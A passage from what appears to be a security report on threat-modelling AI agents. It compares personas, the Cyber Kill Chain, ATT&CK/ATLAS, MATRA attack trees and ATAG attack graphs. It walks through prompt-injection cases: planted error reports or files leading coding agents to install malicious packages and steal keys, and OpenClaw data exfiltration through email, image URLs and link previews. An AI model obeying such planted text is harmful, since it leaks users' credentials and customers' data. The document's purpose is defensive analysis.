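Schneider adapts the method by treating each agent as a persona that may go rogue or be hijacked. The persona description for the web shop's coding agent would include its ability to read and change the shop's code, run commands and use the developer's keys, and the fact that it works too fast for anyone to watch.

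The team then asks what harm this persona could do. It could copy the customer database, delete it, or publish a broken version of the shop. These answers don't depend on how the agent was hijacked, so they also cover routes the team hasn't thought of. Another route appeared within months. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes a 22 October report by Forever Security, which had found a planted file in a customer's Downloads folder with instructions for coding agents to install a package already known to be malicious. This attack didn't involve Sentry, but a wholesaler that had restricted what its agent could install and which keys it could reach would have had some protection against both attacks.

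The agent persona is much less help in setting priorities. Kit's motive explains why Kit would take cloud keys and leave the checkout alone. A hijacked agent serves the hijacker's purpose, so the team still needs Kit, Robin and Ash to work out which harms are likely. An agent that goes rogue without a hijacker may have no motive. It could delete a database because it misunderstood an error message. It is better to write down such an agent's permissions and the damage it could do than to invent a motive for it.

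#### How far to trust an invented attacker

Personas let a team consider attacks that nobody has carried out, but the method provides no way to check whether an attack is realistic or whether the team has created enough personas. Another team might have left out Ash and included a bored teenager. Teams are also likely to invent attackers who resemble those in the news.

Evidence about real attackers can correct some of this, especially for skill. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious use of Claude. The share it rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year it studied to 56% in the second. Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI is helping attackers run more sophisticated operations. It chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the percentages may not hold for attackers in general. But a team that describes Kit as unskilled should ask what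 Kit could do with help from a capable model, and should probably revisit the answer every few months.

### The Cyber Kill Chain: which stages does the attacker still need?

Eric Hutchins, Michael Cloppert and Rohan Amin of the defence company Lockheed Martin published the Cyber Kill Chain in 2011. They divided an intrusion into seven stages and argued that a defender can stop it by breaking any one of them, because the intruder has to complete them all. In an attack tree, the stages would be branches under a single AND node.

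| Stage | Conventional intrusion | Agentjacking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Reconnaissance | Study the target and its staff | Read the website's public code |
| 2 Weaponisation | Build a malicious file | Write the false advice and publish a package |
| 3 Delivery | Send the file to an employee | Send a report to Sentry, from which the agent later fetches it |
| 4 Exploitation | Use a software flaw, or trick a person, to run the code | The model follows the advice and runs the command |
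| 5 Installation | Plant a program that survives a restart | Unnecessary for a single theft |
| 6 Command and control | Keep a channel open for further orders | May be unnecessary, since the program can carry all its orders with it |
| 7 Actions on objectives | Gain more rights, move to other machines, take the data | Take the keys that the developer already has |

The chain gets much shorter from stage 4 onwards, mainly because the attacker's program in Agentjacking inherits from the agent everything the developer can use. A conventional intruder who arrives on a laptop with few rights has to find better credentials, which can take days. Stages 5 and 6 are needed again if the attacker wants to return later, and Muncaster lists lasting access among the dangers Tenet warned of.

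This leaves the defender fewer stages to break and little time between them. Stages 4 and 7 might both happen within one request to the agent, before anyone reads an alert. The earlier stages are slower, because the false report sits in Sentry, perhaps for days, until the developer asks the agent to look at the errors. The wholesaler could use that time to have software remove all free text from error reports, passing on only each error's type and place in the code. Unlike Sentry's filter, this would remove the attacker's advice however it was worded. The agent would also lose some details that help with real errors.

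#### What "authorised" means

Tenet gives a different reason why defences fail, quoted by Hackread: "Every action in the chain is authorized." Security software on laptops and network firewalls look for things the user isn't allowed to do. The agent was allowed to read error reports, download packages and run commands, so these products had nothing to detect. Tenet concludes that the attack can now only be stopped at the agent itself, while it is running.

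The first part of this seems right, although "authorised" covers two things. The developer's account had permission to install the package, but the developer had asked for a repair and never agreed to run a stranger's program. Conventional tools can check the account's permission but have no record of what the developer wanted.

Tenet's conclusion is too strong. Its business is protecting agents, so it has an interest in the answer, and the kill chain includes other points where defenders could act. The wholesaler could keep the free text from reaching the agent, or move the keys somewhere the agent can't read them. The attack also rarely ends with the theft. Kit sells the keys, and whoever buys them has to log in to the cloud account. That login begins a second intrusion, an ordinary use of stolen credentials, which a cloud provider's alerts for logins from unfamiliar places may well catch.

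To suit agents, the kill chain must allow stages to merge or drop out, and perhaps to change order. *The Promptware Kill Chain*, for example, puts reconnaissance after initial access, since planted text can make an agent explore its own surroundings. Agentjacking, however, needs some reconnaissance beforehand to find the key. Defenders also need to record what the agent reads as well as the commands it runs. To see that stage 3 led to stage 4, an analyst has to know which report the agent had read just before it ran the command.

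The kill chain is most helpful once somebody has an attack in mind. It wouldn't have led the wholesaler to Ash's false repair, but it can help to analyse that attack, which skips stages 5 and 6 and ends with an ordinary edit to the code.

### ATT&CK and ATLAS: drawing on what attackers have done

ATT&CK is a catalogue of attackers' behaviour that MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, began in 2013 and published in 2015. MITRE (2026) describes it as "grounded in real-world observations". A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at some point in an intrusion, such as obtaining credentials. A technique is a way to achieve it, and many techniques have more specific sub-techniques. ATT&CK also has entries for known groups of attackers and their campaigns, which list the techniques each has used.

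MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the release notes for version 20 of 13 October, give these totals for the part of ATT&CK that covers company networks:

- 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques;
- 178 groups and 57 campaigns;
- 44 mitigations and 703 detection strategies.

The number of tactics can change without any new behaviour by attackers. In April, MITRE split the tactic "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment", as its *Updates* (2026) for version 19 explain. The release also added techniques focused on AI and an entry on a campaign in which attackers used AI to help break into Mexican government systems.

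ATLAS, MITRE's companion catalogue for attacks on AI systems, grew out of a 2020 project with Microsoft and other organisations. According to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, the November 2025 version had 16 tactics and 84 techniques. ATLAS has grown since. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with companies such as Microsoft and CrowdStrike helped develop or expand more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE now releases updates every month.

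Most of the techniques for agents date from October 2025. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) list several that a reviewer of the web shop could use, including "AI Agent Tool Invocation" and "Credentials from AI Agent Configuration". The following mapping of Agentjacking is illustrative.

| Step | ATT&CK | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Find the public key | Search Victim-Owned Websites | Search Victim-Owned Websites |
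| Plant text that the agent will read | Perhaps one of the AI-focused techniques new in version 20 | LLM Prompt Injection, probably the "Triggered" kind |
| Have the agent run a command | Command and Scripting Interpreter | AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| Collect keys from the laptop | Unsecured Credentials | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration, for keys in the agent's own settings |
| Send the keys to the attacker | One of the techniques under the tactic Exfiltration | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, if the agent itself sends them |

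ATLAS has clearer names for the middle of the attack, where text turns into an action, but ATT&CK fits the end better, because by then an ordinary program is stealing ordinary keys. The last row shows that a detail can determine whether a technique applies. In Tenet's version, the agent starts the program and the program does the sending, so the ATLAS technique whose name seems to fit best doesn't quite apply.

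With a mapping like this, the wholesaler can look up countermeasures and use the same terms as a security company. The mapping has to be applied carefully to agents, though, because detecting malicious commands generally requires distinguishing them from normal ones, and installing packages is normal for a coding agent. The wholesaler may get many false alarms, and if it turns the alarm off, it won't be warned of real attacks either.

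A defender can learn more by mapping several attacks at once. In February 2026, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), a research centre within MITRE, mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without constant supervision. By putting the techniques in order, the team identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Chokepoints resemble the starred leaves in the EchoLeak tree, but one chokepoint can be part of many different attacks.

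### Why catalogues of observed attacks lag behind

An attack appears in a catalogue of observed behaviour only after somebody carries it out, a victim notices and tells others, and an editor writes it up in time for a release. ATT&CK's two main releases of 2026 came out in April and October, so a reviewer who worked only from the April release would have found nothing on a method disclosed in June.

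Noticing an attack on an agent may be the slowest step in cataloguing it. If Tenet is right that Agentjacking looks like normal work to security products, victims will often not know it has happened. Catalogues built on observation will tend to contain the attacks that leave traces, so a method's absence from them is weak evidence that nobody uses it.

ATLAS partly avoids this problem by including attacks that researchers have only demonstrated. The security company Zenity contributed to the first 14 techniques and sub-techniques for agents, drawing on research it had presented at conferences and other published work. Its research arm, Zenity Labs, describes a case study that entered ATLAS in the same way, in which an outsider makes Copilot give false details when asked for a supplier's bank details. Because ATLAS includes such cases, an entry no longer shows that criminals use the technique.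 ATLAS now lets users filter techniques by maturity, which Cunningham and Dotter say helps them tell emerging threats from established ones.

The lag also matters less for techniques than for attack vectors, the concrete ways of carrying them out in a particular system. Prompt injection and the misuse of an agent's tools were both in ATLAS by October 2025, about eight months before Tenet's report. But a reviewer couldn't have learned from ATLAS that Sentry accepts text from anyone and passes it to coding agents in a format that looks trustworthy. Companies will keep discovering such vectors. In August, Tenet announced another attack that uses fake reports, "Ghostjacking", and said that half of the Fortune 500 companies were vulnerable, as Coker (2026) reports in *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*. From that description, a reviewer could probably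 classify it under the same techniques as Agentjacking. To find the vector in advance, someone at the wholesaler would have had to check, for each of the agent's tools, who can write what it returns.

Personas have the opposite weakness. A team could have invented Kit in 2025, before anyone had demonstrated the attack, but it could not have shown a sceptical manager that Kit was worth spending money on. The file that Forever Security found in October makes Kit more believable, but it is uncertain evidence because the company stopped the agent before any code ran and couldn't determine how the file had got there.

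A reviewer can combine the two by inventing personas first and then looking up their methods in ATT&CK and ATLAS. Most of Kit's steps have an entry. Ash's prompt injection has one too, but the harmful repair may not, and the wholesaler would have to test it before spending much on a defence.

### What each method needs

The following estimates are rough judgements for a review of the web shop's coding agent alone.

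| Method | Effort | Skill | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA | Several days, then a shorter review for each new connection | Threat modelling, security testing and estimating losses | Business objectives, a diagram of the system, recent attack reports, and the likelihood and cost of an attack |
| Persona non grata | An afternoon for a small team, plus time to test the results | Knowledge of the business and some imagination; a security specialist to judge what is feasible | Who can reach the system, who might profit from misusing it, and what the agent may do |
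| Cyber Kill Chain | A few hours for each attack | Some experience of investigating intrusions | An account of the attack, the defences at each stage, and logs of what the agent read and did |
| ATT&CK and ATLAS | About a day, then a check after relevant releases | Familiarity with the catalogues and enough technical knowledge to choose the right entry | The current versions, the agent's tools and permissions, and who can write the text it reads |

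## MATRA: attack trees for a personal assistant agent

The wholesaler's attack tree put a price on every step. Reviewers often can't say whether a step would cost an attacker $400 or $4,000, but they can usually say whether it is easy or hard. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) turns rough ratings of this kind into a risk score. The name stands for Modeling Attacks and Threats for Risk Assessment, and the method adapts NIST's 2012 general guide to risk assessment. The team, from KU Leuven, IBM and other institutions, demonstrated it in May 2026 on OpenClaw, the open-source agent for which MITRE's researchers had mapped attack techniques in February.

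MATRA's example is a solo developer who runs an online booking platform and uses the OpenClaw agent on a personal workstation. The developer gives it instructions through the messaging app Telegram, and an email plugin lets it read and answer customers' support requests. The agent can run commands, edit files, browse the web, send messages and store long-term memories. It also has unrestricted access to the production database, which holds all customer details, bookings and invoices. The website and the payment system use the same database. OpenClaw's sandbox, an isolated environment for running tools, is switched off.

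### Four stages

The reviewer starts with system analysis, using the documentation, code and settings to draw a data flow diagram that shows what there is to protect and how data gets in and out. Here there are seven assets: the keys to outside services, the messaging accounts, the workspace files, the agent's memory, the agent software, the database and the platform's customers. The customers count as an asset because the agent writes to them in the developer's name, so an attacker could use the agent to trick them into giving up their passwords.

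In the second stage, impact assessment, the reviewer chooses the threat sources, which can be people or accidents, and drops any that lack a motive or a realistic way in. Four remain here:

- a malicious customer with low capability;
- a competitor with moderate capability;
- an opportunistic outsider, somewhere between the two;
- accidents, for which capability has no meaning.

The reviewer then asks the business how much harm it would suffer if each asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability, and records the answer as Low, Moderate or High. This produces nine impact scenarios, such as "customer records stolen from the database". Eight are rated High, and poisoned memory is rated Moderate. That rating may be too low if poisoned memory can enable a theft, as the wholesaler's false note did.

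In the third stage, the reviewer builds a tree for each impact scenario. The scenario is the root, and below it are objectives, all of which the attacker must achieve. To steal data, the attacker has to manipulate the model and also get the data out. Under each objective, the reviewer lists techniques from catalogues such as OWASP's and MITRE's, and under each technique, attack vectors from the data flow diagram. For example, indirect prompt injection is a technique, and indirect prompt injection through a support email is a vector.

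MATRA therefore uses all three of Shostack's starting points. The assets determine the roots of the attack trees, the threat sources determine the attacker's capability, and the architecture diagram supplies the attack vectors. *OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026), a component-centred review of the same agent, applies MAESTRO's seven layers and rates prompt injection through messaging channels as critical in its own right. In MATRA, an injection has no impact rating of its own, and its importance depends on the scenarios it can lead to.

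### The scoring rule

In the last stage, risk quantification, each vector gets two ratings. Capability fit compares the attacker's capability with the skill that the vector requires.

| Attacker's capability | Low skill required | Moderate skill required | High skill required |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | High |
| Moderate | High | High | Moderate |
| Low | High | Moderate | Low |

Residual success likelihood is the chance that the vector works despite the controls in place. A vector with no relevant control gets a High rating. A second table combines the two ratings into the vector's likelihood.

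| Capability fit | Low residual success | Moderate residual success | High residual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Moderate | High | High |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |

An objective takes the likelihood of its most likely vector, because the attacker will choose the easiest way. The scenario takes the likelihood of its least likely objective, because the attacker needs all of them:

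L = min over objectives (max over vectors of the vector's likelihood)

Risk combines the likelihood L with the impact. If Low counts as 1, Moderate as 2 and High as 3, the score is the product of the two. A 9 is "Very High", 6 is "High", 3 and 4 are "Moderate", 2 is "Low" and 1 is "Very Low". A scenario with a High impact therefore scores at least 3, or "Moderate", however good the controls are.

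### Stealing customer data

A malicious customer wants the personal details and booking records of the platform's other customers, so they send a support request with instructions hidden in an attachment. When the agent reads the attachment, the instructions make it look up the records and send them out in a single turn. The impact is High because leaking personal data has legal consequences.

The likelihood of manipulating the model is High and stays High throughout, since reading customers' mail is part of the agent's job. What varies is how easily the data can leave. Van hamme and colleagues describe four ways out:

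- **Upload:** the agent runs a command that sends the data to a web server.
- **Email:** the agent mails the data to the attacker.
- **Image:** the agent's Telegram reply contains an image whose web address includes the data. The app fetches the image automatically, much as the browser did in EchoLeak.
- **Link:** the reply contains an ordinary link with the data in it, which somebody has to click.

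Van hamme and colleagues consider three measures. A sandbox runs commands in a container without network access. An allow-list restricts who can receive the agent's email. Output sanitisation removes or rewrites web addresses that contain encoded data before a reply reaches Telegram. The table shows the residual success of each way out and the resulting risk. Van hamme and colleagues give the scores for the first, second and last rows, and the other two follow from their rule.

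| Measures | Upload | Email | Image | Link | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | High | High | High | Moderate | 9 |
| Sandbox | Low | High | High | Moderate | 9 |
| Sandbox and allow-list | Low | Low | High | Moderate | 9 |
| Allow-list and sanitisation | High | Low | Low | Low | 9 |
| All three | Low | Low | Low | Low | 3 |

The sandbox alone does not lower the risk because it closes only one of the four ways out. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* documentation, commands run in the container but the gateway stays on the host machine. The gateway connects the model, the tools and the messaging channels, and it sends the emails and Telegram replies, so removing the container's network access does not affect it. The sandbox is still necessary because the risk stays at 9 if the developer takes the other two measures without it.

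Sources disagree about whether the sandbox is still off by default. The documentation, as of May 2026, describes it as off. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) reports that versions since the end of March use it automatically if the necessary software is installed. The score for this scenario is 9 either way.

#### A missing objective

A container with no network access normally couldn't query the database either, which would prevent the theft but also much of the agent's useful work. Van hamme and colleagues assume the database stays reachable because the agent needs it. Their tree also has no separate objective for reaching the data, whereas the EchoLeak tree had a leaf for confidential material being in the same prompt.

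Adding that objective reveals another possible defence, which is to let the agent look up only the records of the customer whose support request it is answering. If that makes reaching other customers' records unlikely, the risk falls to 3 with no restrictions on email or replies, because a scenario is only as likely as its least likely objective. This defence takes one measure instead of three, but software outside the model would have to enforce it and would need a reliable way to identify who sent the request.

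#### How reliable is the 3?

The allow-list may not stop this attacker, who is a customer. The agent answers support requests, so customers' addresses presumably have to be on the list. The agent could then send everyone's records to the attacker's approved address. If email stays at High, so does the objective, and the risk is still 9. The developer would also have to check what the emails contain, or approve each one before it goes out.

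Data might also leave through the browser. Van hamme and colleagues note in their appendix that the browser tool runs outside the container, and neither the allow-list nor the sanitisation of replies restricts which web addresses it opens. The developer should test that route before relying on the lower score.

Links may also be more dangerous than their Moderate rating suggests. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports that in OpenClaw's default set-up, Telegram fetches a preview of any link the agent sends, so the data leaks without the user clicking. This doesn't affect the default score, which is already 9. But a developer who used the sandbox and the allow-list and removed images but not links from replies would expect a risk score of 6 when it is really 9. OpenClaw has a setting that turns the previews off.

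The risk score of 3 also depends on who the attacker is. In the combination table, a Low residual success gives a Low likelihood only if the capability fit is Moderate or lower. A customer with low capability meets that condition for a vector that requires moderate skill. The competitor has moderate capability, so the fit for the same vector would be High, the likelihood would be Moderate, and the risk would fall only to 6. A customer who gets help from a capable AI model might need the same rating as the competitor.

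The same check casts doubt on another of the nine scenarios, in which a competitor plants text on a webpage that makes the agent run a database query demanding enough to take down the booking platform. Limits on queries reduce the risk from 9 to 3. For an attacker with moderate capability, the tables give a 3 only if the query requires High skill, yet the example query fits on one line. With a lower skill rating, the risk would fall only to 6.

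The High rating for manipulating the model may be too pessimistic. In the tests reported in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026), two of the models used with OpenClaw, Claude and Qwen, consistently resisted indirect prompt injection, and the developer in the MATRA example uses Claude. If the rating were Moderate, the default risk would be 6. But High seems safer, because those tests used a single injection scenario, and Nasr and colleagues found that defences that stop fixed attacks often fail against an attacker who adapts.

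### Damage without an attacker

MATRA can also score accidents. In one scenario, the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the "unpaid" condition, so it cancels every booking older than 90 days, including paid ones. Customers receive false cancellation notices, the payment system tries to issue refunds, and the reports show the wrong revenue.

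Here too, harm requires both that the model makes a mistake and that the mistaken command changes the data. An accident has no attacker capability to rate, so the reviewer estimates the initial likelihood of the mistake, which Van hamme and colleagues rate Moderate. No control reduces this likelihood, so the combination table would raise it to High, but for accidents they cap the result at the initial estimate. The likelihood that the command changes the data is High because the agent has full write access. The combined likelihood is the lower of the two, Moderate, and with a High impact the risk is 2 × 3 = 6.

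If the agent's database account is read-only, the likelihood of changing the data becomes Low and the risk falls to 3, although the model is just as likely to make the mistake as before. The sandbox doesn't help, because the agent needs to reach the database.

The team rates the impact of accidental damage to the database as Moderate and deliberate damage as High, but the scenario uses High because MATRA takes the highest rating across all threat sources. With the Moderate rating for accidents, the risk would be 4 by default and 2 with the read-only account. The read-only account looks worthwhile either way, but a developer comparing accidents with attacks could rank them in the wrong order.

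The read-only account also prevents the agent from doing what the developer asked. Van hamme and colleagues suggest instead that the database hold each change until a person confirms it, but they don't give a score for this. It would keep the agent useful, provided the person sees how many bookings the command affects and not just the command. Either measure could fail if the agent finds another way into the database. In this example, a file in the agent's workspace contains the production database's credentials, so the developer would have to remove that file as well as create the new account.

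### What the rule does to probabilities

Replacing Low, Moderate and High with probabilities shows how the rule behaves, although the ratings themselves are not probabilities. Suppose an objective has three independent vectors, each with a 0.3 chance of success. The probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, but MATRA takes the maximum, 0.3. Suppose a scenario has two independent objectives with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. The probability that both succeed is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, but MATRA takes the minimum, 0.5.

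The maximum therefore understates the risk from having several vectors, and the minimum overstates the chance of achieving several objectives. Sometimes these errors nearly cancel. If an attack requires both the objective with three vectors and another with a 0.5 chance, the true probability is about 0.33 and MATRA gives 0.3. But with ten vectors, the true probability is about 0.49 and MATRA still gives 0.3.

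Independence is a strong assumption. If any text that fools the model in an email, a document or a webpage would also fool it in the other two, then trying all three adds nothing and 0.3 is correct. Similarly, the minimum is correct if the attacker achieves the easier objective whenever they achieve the harder one. The probability that at least one vector works is never below the maximum, and the probability that all objectives succeed is never above the minimum. The rule is exact when successes overlap as much as possible, and real attacks probably fall between that and independence.

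*Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2022) sets out the more usual calculation, which multiplies the probabilities of all the steps in each possible attack and takes the highest product. This is the probability of the most likely single attack. In the example with three vectors at 0.3 and another objective at 0.5, it is 0.15, half of MATRA's figure.

MATRA's cruder rule has an advantage when the same step serves two objectives. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (2025) gives the example of an intruder who must pass a turnstile and then an office door. A forged badge costs $100 and opens both. Without it, the intruder can distract the guard for $30 and sneak through the door for $80. An analyst who works up the tree one node at a time picks the cheaper option at each barrier and gets $110, which is more than the price of the badge. Multiplying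 probabilities causes a similar problem because it counts a shared step twice. Taking minimums and maximums avoids this, since repeating a rating changes neither.

### The weakest link and the full attack surface

Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact. To partly address this, they recommend looking at each tree in two ways. The weakest-link view, which gives the scores of 9, 6 and 3, covers only the easiest complete attack. The full-attack-surface view covers every vector that could work.

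In the customer-data scenario, the sandbox leaves the weakest-link score at 9 but reduces the number of exfiltration vectors rated High from three to two. A developer who looked only at the score might decide that the sandbox was useless and never reach the combination of measures that works. The vector count shows the progress, but relying on it alone could lead the developer to overlook that the customer can still steal everything by email. The weakest-link score is better for judging whether the current risk is acceptable, and the full attack surface helps in planning the next measure. But Van hamme and colleagues give no formula for the full attack surface, so two reviewers could summarise it differently.

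*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) instead calculates likelihood for a complete attack path by combining exploitability scores along it. The scores come from CVSS, the standard severity scale used to rate EchoLeak. Impact appears only at the root, as in MATRA.

The larger uncertainty in MATRA is in the ratings, which come from expert judgement. Van hamme and colleagues keep the scales coarse and record a rating for every node, so that others can see and challenge the ratings. They also acknowledge that trees may be incomplete, although a newly discovered technique is easy to add in the right place. They have applied MATRA only to a single agent, and the method might need extending for systems in which agents pass messages to one another. ATAG uses attack graphs for those systems instead. MATRA also leaves out privacy-specific threats, which matter for a database full of personal details.

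They suggest using data from attack tests or operating logs to improve the ratings. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026), for example, reports 205 attacks on QClaw, a variant of OpenClaw, of which 113 succeeded. The success rate was 80% for getting data out but only 27.3% for initial access. The 80% rate supports a High rating for the ways of getting data out. The 27.3% rate can't simply replace the rating for prompt injection, because "initial access" in those tests included more conventional methods, such as leaked access tokens.

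### Testing the controls on a tree

A reviewer can also measure how well the particular controls in a tree work. Schneider (2026), in *Verifying agentic AI controls with attack tree micro simulations*, calls an untested attack tree a hypothesis and proposes six steps for checking it:

1. Start from a finished tree with the controls marked on it.
2. Choose the nodes where a failure would matter most.
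3. For each of these, write down what the control should do and what would count as a failure.
4. Attack the control directly, without going through the earlier steps of the attack.
5. Enter the result in the tree and see which paths are now open.
6. Label each node with the strength of its evidence, and repeat important tests after major changes.

Good candidates for step 2 include controls that several paths depend on, controls that are the only barrier on a path, and pairs of controls meant to back each other up. Filters that use a language model also need testing, because they work only some of the time. In MATRA's customer-data tree, reply sanitisation would be an obvious choice. Testers could give it web addresses written in many different ways, including the kind that got past Copilot's link filter, and count how many get through.

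Schneider argues that testing controls one at a time doesn't repeat the fault Schneider finds in component-by-component STRIDE reviews, because the attack tree determines which controls to test and what a failure would mean for the rest of the system. The most dangerous paths still need an end-to-end test, since testing a control directly can't show whether an attacker could reach it.

The evidence labels, from weakest to strongest, are "assumed", "design-reviewed", "lab-validated", "end-to-end validated" and "regression-tested", where the last means that the control has passed on several versions of the system. On this scale, most ratings in the OpenClaw example would be assumed or design-reviewed. Labelling them would take little work and would show readers which parts of a score of 3 nobody had tested.

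#### Measured rates still need careful arithmetic

In a talk, Schneider supposes that an injection filter stops 85% of attacks and that a second control, which checks whether the agent is still pursuing its assigned task, stops 70%. If the two controls fail independently, 0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5% of attacks get past both. If every attack that gets past the filter also gets past the second control, 15% do. One of Schneider's example limits for high-impact paths is 5%, which this path would meet under the first assumption but not the second.

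Schneider warns against simply multiplying, because the same kind of text often defeats several controls. MATRA uses the minimum, which would give 15%. This is the worst case, so it is a sensible figure until somebody has tested both controls with the same attacks.

Running more tests also makes the measured bypass rate more precise. If 6 of 40 attacks get past a filter, the measured rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 29%. With 60 of 400, the interval narrows to about 12% to 19%. Schneider considers 30 to 50 attempts enough for a rough estimate at a node with little impact, and recommends properly calculating the sample size for important nodes. People should also check a sample of the results, because the programs that judge whether an attack succeeded make mistakes.

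A bypass rate also applies to a single attempt, so an attacker who keeps trying can have a much higher chance of getting through, as with the wholesaler's mail filter. MATRA's capability rating doesn't include persistence, so a reviewer who enters measured rates in a MATRA tree would have to decide separately how many attempts to assume.

Schneider's proposal is sensible but has no measured results to support it. The 85% and 15% figures are examples, as is the talk's statement that removing a network allow-list makes data theft eight times as likely. It remains to be shown how often such tests would change the ranking of risks in a real tree, and whether their cost would be reasonable.

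*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect of controls from a model of how an attack develops. In the model, the system moves at random between states such as "compromised", "detected", "contained" and "catastrophic", at rates that depend on the controls. The effectiveness of a set of controls, K, is the probability of catastrophe within a given time under a baseline policy, divided by the probability with the controls. For a simulated warehouse robot, the controls reduce the probability of catastrophe within 0.75 seconds from about 77% to 51%, so K is about 1.5.

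Karim and colleagues also recommend modelling overlapping controls together instead of multiplying their effects. Their model is more precise than a rating of Low or High, but it still needs a source for its transition rates. Their overall risk scores are suitable only for comparisons, since they are not calibrated to actual losses. The booking platform's developer would need the kind of measurements Schneider proposes before this model could give a better answer than MATRA's tables.

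## ATAG: attack graphs for systems of several agents

Van hamme and colleagues tried MATRA on a single agent. Suppose the furniture wholesaler replaces its agent with three:

- an intake agent, which reads customers' mail and summarises each request;
- a research agent, which looks up products on the shared drive and on suppliers' websites;
- a reply agent, which answers the customer and saves notes in a shared memory file that the intake agent reads before the next mail.

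An attacker's text can now pass from one agent to another. In the table, an agent is "compromised" if it is following that text.

| State | What can cause it |
|---|---|
| Intake agent compromised | A hostile mail, or a false note in the shared memory |
| Research agent compromised | A message from the compromised intake agent, or a hostile supplier page |
| Reply agent compromised | A message from the compromised research agent |
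| False note in the shared memory | The compromised reply agent |
| Discount list sent to an outsider | The compromised reply agent |
| False delivery date sent to a customer | The compromised reply agent |

An attack tree is a poor way to represent this because it repeats nodes. The last two rows describe separate harms, so each needs its own tree, and both trees include the same three agents, the hostile mail and the supplier page. That makes 12 nodes, and each further harm the reply agent can do adds six more.

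The trees also never end, because an attacker can compromise the intake agent through the false note, plant the note through the reply agent, and compromise the reply agent through the intake agent. The analyst has to cut the branch somewhere, but this can hide a risk, even though an attacker who can plant the note already controls the reply agent. The note outlasts the attack, so it can compromise the intake agent again the next morning even if the wholesaler deletes the hostile mail.

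An attack graph contains each state once, so different paths can meet at the same state. The same system needs eight nodes, and adding another harm adds one more. The graph also shows that both ways in pass through the research agent's message to the reply agent. If software reduced that message to a product, a price and a date, hostile instructions could no longer get through, although a compromised research agent could still fill in a false date.

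Attack graphs are much older than AI agents. According to *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023), the oldest kind is the privilege graph, which shows how a user with one set of permissions can acquire another. *Thinking in Graphs* (2026) describes how later researchers generated attack graphs of computer networks automatically, first by model checking (a systematic search of a system's possible states) and then with logical rules in a tool called MulVAL.

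### From facts to attack steps

Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, extended MulVAL to applications made of several agents. The user first describes the application as a list of facts:

- which agents receive the user's request and which produce the final output;
- which tools each agent has;
- which agents communicate directly, and whether they do so through short-term memory, long-term memory or by passing on their output;
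- which agents exchange information indirectly, through shared storage;
- which agents deal with outside systems, such as websites or a mail server;
- which model each agent uses, which attacks are known to work on that model, and which guardrails are missing.

MulVAL then applies rules to the facts. Each rule has a conclusion that holds if all its conditions do, so it works like an AND node. Rules with the same conclusion work like the branches of an OR node.

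One of the two test applications plans trips. Its first agent extracts the destination from the user's request, the second researches it on the web, and the third writes the itinerary. Three rules produce the whole attack graph:

1. An agent is vulnerable to prompt injection if it receives the user's input, its model has a known weakness to malicious links, and nothing sanitises the input.
2. An agent is vulnerable to "excessive agency" if an agent that meets rule 1 sends it messages, its model has a known weakness to malicious outside content, and it uses the internet.
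3. An agent is vulnerable to misinformation if it produces the final output, an agent that meets rule 2 sends it messages, and planted content can mislead its model.

Rule 1 applies to the first agent. Its conclusion becomes a condition of rule 2, and rule 2's conclusion becomes a condition of rule 3. The rules form a single path that ends with an itinerary sending the traveller to a place the attacker chose.

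The rules treat a guardrail as either missing or fully effective. If the developer adds input sanitisation to the first agent, rule 1 no longer applies and the whole attack disappears from the graph. Given the results of Nasr and colleagues, a reviewer should hesitate to delete a path because the developer has added a filter.

The known attacks come from a database that the team built because it found no standard one for language models. It has 44 records covering 37 model versions, taken from three papers and the team's own attacks. Each record lists the attack, the model version, the technique and the severity, along with a success rate if the source reported one. The record for Phantom Exfiltration, for example, lists a 64% success rate on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The database is public and open to contributions, but it is too small to cover most models a reviewer would encounter,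 and MulVAL treats a model with no record as safe.

### Finding and scoring paths

ATAG's first algorithm starts a path from every rule that needs only facts. The second algorithm extends a path by one step, and copies the path for each rule if a conclusion feeds into several. The two algorithms repeat this until every path has reached a final goal, and then rank the paths by risk.

ATAG scores a step by multiplying together the success rates and earlier scores among its conditions and a risk score for the rule itself. If the three attacks on the trip planner succeeded 80%, 50% and 60% of the time, and every rule had a risk score of 1, the path would score 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. MATRA, which takes the minimum, would give 0.5.

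Multiplication works for a simple chain but not when paths meet, as they do in the second test application, which answers email. An orchestrator assigns the work, a fetcher retrieves the mail, a categorizer and a prioritizer sort it, and a drafter writes and sends replies. In the attack, an outsider's first mail gets the categorizer to reveal its instructions, which the drafter sends back in a reply. The outsider uses them to write a second mail, which makes the drafter search the inbox for confidential messages and reply with excerpts.

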